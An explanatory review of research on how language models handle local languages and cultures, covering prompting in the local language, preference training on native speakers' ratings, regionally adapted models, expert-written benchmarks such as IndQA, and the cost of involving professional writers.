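Writers who prompt in English and translate the answer might get better results by using the target language from the start. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested this with multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and about 80 models. Some questions were about local culture and others about general subjects, and the models answered both kinds in English and in the local language. The researchers assumed that

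P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)),

where each question has one difficulty in both languages, and a model has a separate ability for each language and kind of question. On general questions, ability was on average 0.79 lower in the local language. If a model had an 80% chance of answering a question correctly in English, a drop of that size would leave it with a 64% chance.

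On cultural questions, ability was higher in the local language for Chinese (by 0.48) and French (by 0.42), but lower or about the same for most other languages. The four proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better in the local language in most cases. Asking about local culture in the local language therefore probably works better with a strong chatbot, while a small open model may do better in English. Results from *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of practical tasks in 14 languages, also favour local languages. In one experiment, accuracy was 36.4% with English prompts, apparently about 8 percentage points lower than with the original prompts.

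Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can access cultural knowledge better through the local language, but that weaker skills in that language often hide this. They take the difference between the two languages on cultural questions and subtract the difference on general ones. For Chinese, this gives 0.48 − (−0.44) = 0.92. The result was positive in 98% of combinations of model and language.

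Translation could explain part of this result. The general questions come from an exam translated out of English, while the cultural ones were originally in the local language and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it lowers local-language scores on the general questions and English scores on the cultural ones, and both effects increase the final figure. Native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, which should have limited the problem.

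Telling a model to answer in English "as a native speaker" of another language is not a good substitute for having it answer in that language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared the two methods on 600 questions about personal relationships, with eight models and 12 languages besides English. In one example, a boyfriend always responds to criticism by saying he didn't mean to. GPT-5.5's Korean answer, translated into English, suggested telling him "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". When it answered in English as a Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility.

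Across all the questions, the "native speaker" answers used more friendly words but paid less attention to the other person's feelings, as rated by GPT-4o. When the models had to choose an action, the "native speaker" prompts also led them to recommend confrontation more often. No Korean speakers judged which advice was better, so the study shows that the choice of method affects the advice, but not which method is more authentic.

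People who prompt in English may get worse answers if their English is weak. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that more fluent prompts generally got better responses, even when they asked for much the same thing. A prompt's content and mechanics mattered more than its vocabulary. A copywriter who isn't confident in English has another reason to use their own language, if the chatbot handles it well.

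### Training on native speakers' preferences

In post-training, developers can use the judgments of people who know the culture. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab, Japanese and some foreign cultures, along with 31,700 answers. Most of the questions came from existing datasets, but native speakers wrote 646 new ones about customs and everyday knowledge. They looked for ideas in online posts about culture shock, because people rarely write about what everyone around them already knows. Native speakers then rated each answer from 1 to 10.

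The main training method was direct preference optimization. For each question, it takes the highest-rated answer and the lowest-rated one and adjusts the model to reduce

−log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))]).

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is that probability before training, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), and β controls how strongly the model responds to a preference. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the formula gives 0.69. If the good answer becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, it gives 0.22 with β = 1.

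The researchers trained four small models and tested them on 150 new questions per culture. GPT-4o scored how well each answer matched a human-written reference. Its scores correlated closely with native speakers' ratings (0.93).

| Model | Chinese: before | After | Arabic: before | After | Japanese: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 6.49 | 6.89 | 5.33 | 5.84 | 5.09 | 5.28 |
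| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.28 | 7.61 | 4.61 | 5.06 | 3.78 | 3.97 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.78 | 4.88 | 3.30 | 3.86 | 2.63 | 3.11 |
| Mistral (7B) | 3.53 | 3.61 | 2.11 | 2.38 | 2.34 | 2.35 |

All the average scores rose, with the largest increase, 29%, for Llama in Chinese. The training usually worked better than training on much larger sets of general preferences. But the trained models still scored far below GPT-4o, which scored between 8.05 and 8.73 without this training.

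Guo and colleagues conclude that models with more cultural knowledge benefit more from training. Mistral's results support this, but in all three languages Llama had the second-lowest score before training and gained the most. A minimum level of knowledge may be necessary, but beyond that the pattern is unclear.

The improvement was smallest for questions about language, proverbs and slang. Averaged over the four models and three languages, these scores rose by about 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for everyday knowledge. This makes sense, because a model learns little about one proverb from a preference between answers about another. Because the gain was so small, *CARE* offers little evidence of fewer errors in idioms.

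The answers in *CARE* are free text, which makes it a better test than multiple choice, but they are still answers to questions rather than emails or stories. A newer project, *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026), also has an LLM judge rate cultural appropriateness against a reference answer. This works better for questions with a known answer than for advertisements, which can be good in many ways.

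### Training on more natural requests

*The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2025) changed the requests in the training examples instead of collecting preferences. Developers often translate these requests from English, so a German model may be trained on requests to plan a Thanksgiving dinner. The researchers had Gemma 3 (27B) rewrite translated requests in 12 languages to sound more natural. In another version, Gemma also adapted the content, for instance by replacing Thanksgiving with Christmas for German. Gemma then wrote the answers, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set.

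In creative writing, an LLM judge preferred the model trained on natural requests to the one trained on plain translations 63.8% of the time, and 66.1% when cultural adaptation was added. Training answers in all three sets were about the same length, so length probably doesn't explain the preference. The judge may itself be biased toward translationese, in which case the real improvement could be larger.

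People also compared some of the texts in German and Spanish, and clearly preferred the new model, often citing grammar, fluency and creativity. However, the version they judged was trained on a set that also included more difficult requests, with answers 58% longer than those in the translated set, so they may have liked the more elaborate writing as much as the more natural language. No one checked the texts in the lower-resource languages, such as Basque and Welsh, where the rewriting model was more likely to make mistakes.

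### Models for one language or region

Developers can also continue pretraining a general model on text in one language. The Swallow models, for example, are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with additional Japanese training. Guo and colleagues tested them on the Japanese questions in *CARE* and then trained the smaller ones on its preference data. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

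| Model | Original | Swallow version | Swallow version after *CARE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2.63 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 5.09 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral (7B) | 2.34 | 3.41 | 3.81 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 5.82 | 7.30 | Not tested |

Additional Japanese training helped far more than the preferences did. It raised Llama's score for language, proverbs and slang from 1.97 to 4.63, whereas training the original model on *CARE* had lowered it slightly. A small Swallow model could also match or beat a general model several times its size. But the strongest general models of the time still scored higher, at 8.27 for GPT-4o and 8.45 for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o was also the judge, so it may have scored its own answers too highly, but that wouldn't explain DeepSeek's score.

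Zhang and colleagues examined five other adapted models, including Krikri and Meltemi for Greek and Bielik for Polish. All five answered cultural questions better in their own language than in English, while general models on average did slightly worse or about the same. But a model can also get this result by becoming worse at English, and the comparison doesn't show whether Bielik knows more about Poland than GPT-5.4 does.

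Other regional developers train their models from scratch. The Indian company SarvamAI announced one such model, Sarvam 105B, at the India AI Impact Summit 2026. It scored 18 on a general index of ability, compared with 8 for the company's previous model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). But a general index doesn't measure how natural the model's Hindi or Tamil sounds.

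None of these comparisons had native speakers read advertisements or stories from a regional model and a leading general one side by side. The regional model would not necessarily do better, since among the Korean voice assistants in *LoCar*, models from Korean companies were worse at keeping to one speech level. A regional model can still be a good choice for other reasons, for example if a company needs to run it on its own computers.

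### Tests written by local experts

Developers need to know where their models fail before they can improve them. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of knowledge and reasoning about Indian culture, with 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish. A group of 261 experts from across India wrote the questions directly in the test languages instead of translating them, and peers reviewed their work. The group included journalists, linguists, a Malayalam poet and a Telugu screenwriter with more than 750 films.

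For each question, the experts also wrote an ideal answer and a list of things an answer should include or avoid, each worth a number of points. A language model checks which items an answer satisfies, and the score is the share of points earned. If the items are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer satisfies the first and third, it gets 70%. The model therefore doesn't need its own standard for a good answer about Bengali poetry. But an answer in stilted Bengali could get full marks unless the expert had listed style as a criterion.

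Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, reported the first scores:

- GPT-5: 34.9%
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 34.3%
- Grok 4: 28.5%
- GPT-4o: 20.3%
- GPT-4 Turbo: 12.1%

These scores date from November 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard by keeping only questions that most of its own best models had failed, so GPT-5's score of 34.9% doesn't mean that it got two thirds of ordinary questions about India wrong. The selection may also have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, and the 0.6-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini is weak evidence of which was better. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across languages, because each language has different questions.

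IndQA reduces errors only if developers act on the results. It helps track progress between versions of a model, but a newer version could score higher by answering questions about temple architecture more accurately, with no change in the tone of the emails it writes.

### Better writing or higher scores

The table shows what improved with each remedy and who judged it.

| Remedy | What improved | Who judged it |
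|---|---|---|
| Stating the audience and etiquette | Appropriateness of translated emails | Native speakers |
| Adding local knowledge to the prompt | Cultural accuracy of English stories | Two people per story |
| Training on natural, adapted requests | Preference for creative writing | People for German and Spanish, an LLM judge for all 12 languages |
| Asking in the local language | Accuracy on cultural questions, mainly for strong models | An answer key |
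| Training on *CARE* | Answers to cultural questions | GPT-4o |
| Additional training in one language | Answers to cultural questions | GPT-4o |

Only the first three remedies have been tested by having people judge emails or stories, and those people gave ratings and preferences rather than counting errors. A story can get a higher rating because it is livelier and still contain just as many mistakes. In *TALES*, Gemini's stories were the most relatable even though Llama's had fewer errors.

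The more direct evidence of fewer errors comes from two narrow cases. Working out the user's background first led to more correct units, and prompts in Persian led to more of the expected taarof replies. The same remedies could plausibly help with a wedding story or a festival advertisement, but nobody tested this in the studies above. A developer could also have an LLM judge check each text, though giving such judges definitions and examples of the error categories improved them only slightly.

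### Involving professional writers

Ivanova and colleagues propose that professional writers help test and develop chatbots. They argue that writers notice problems of style, idiom and culture that benchmarks miss, and that they routinely judge texts for paying clients. This is a good reason to involve writers in reducing the errors that other remedies address least well. A copywriter who changes *Sie* to *Du* for a village festival has to consider the reader, the occasion and the client, which exam-style benchmark questions leave out.

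Writers' edits could also serve directly as training examples. Preference training needs pairs of answers in which one is preferred over the other, and here the writer's version would be preferred over the chatbot's. Each pair must include the original request so that the model can learn when the edit is appropriate.

Writers are already involved to some extent. The people in the survey mainly write texts for AI developers, including post-training data, and IndQA's experts include several professional writers. Chatbots still make these errors, so hiring writers is evidently not enough. It may matter more whether developers ask writers to judge finished texts and explain their changes, or only to produce many example answers quickly.

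If two writers each spend half an hour on each of 500 texts, the work takes 500 hours per language. At $18 an hour, the rate Guo and colleagues paid their Chinese and Arabic annotators, this costs $9,000. At $60 an hour, it costs $30,000 per language, or $1.5 million for 50 languages. A large AI company could easily afford this for each major release, but most university groups could not. Developers could reduce the cost by having ordinary native speakers check customs and facts, and using professionals only for tone and idiom.

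Money doesn't help much when a language has few writers to hire. In the survey, Bemba and Yoruba each had a single rater. One rater can point out obvious mistakes, but nobody can tell that rater's personal taste from the community's usage. Where few people write for a living, developers could also ask radio presenters, teachers and translators, who choose words for an audience every day.

Editors often learn to correct text towards the standard language, so their preferences could teach a chatbot to replace Hinglish with formal Hindi or Moroccan Arabic with standard Arabic. Any small group of annotators can pass on its own preferences in this way. *CARE* relied on two Arab annotators, plus a third to check a sample, for a region with many dialects and customs. Their high agreement doesn't show that people in Casablanca and Kuwait would agree with them. Recruiting writers from several regions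 and recording which variety each one edits would reduce the risk but raise the cost.

**Fear of replacement.** In the survey, 18% of writers saw AI as a significant threat to their work. Another 43% saw a potential threat but thought human expertise remained essential, and 23% saw a minor threat. Chatbot users were as worried as non-users. The survey probably understates resistance to training chatbots, because writers who refuse such work are unlikely to be on a platform that offers it.

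Copywriters' fear of losing work is reasonable, since clients have less reason to pay for corrections that a chatbot no longer needs. Writers may accept testing more readily than training, because developers need new judgments whenever they release a model. But companies can also train on the corrections writers make during a test, so writers would need to know in advance how a company will use their work and be able to set a price for each use.
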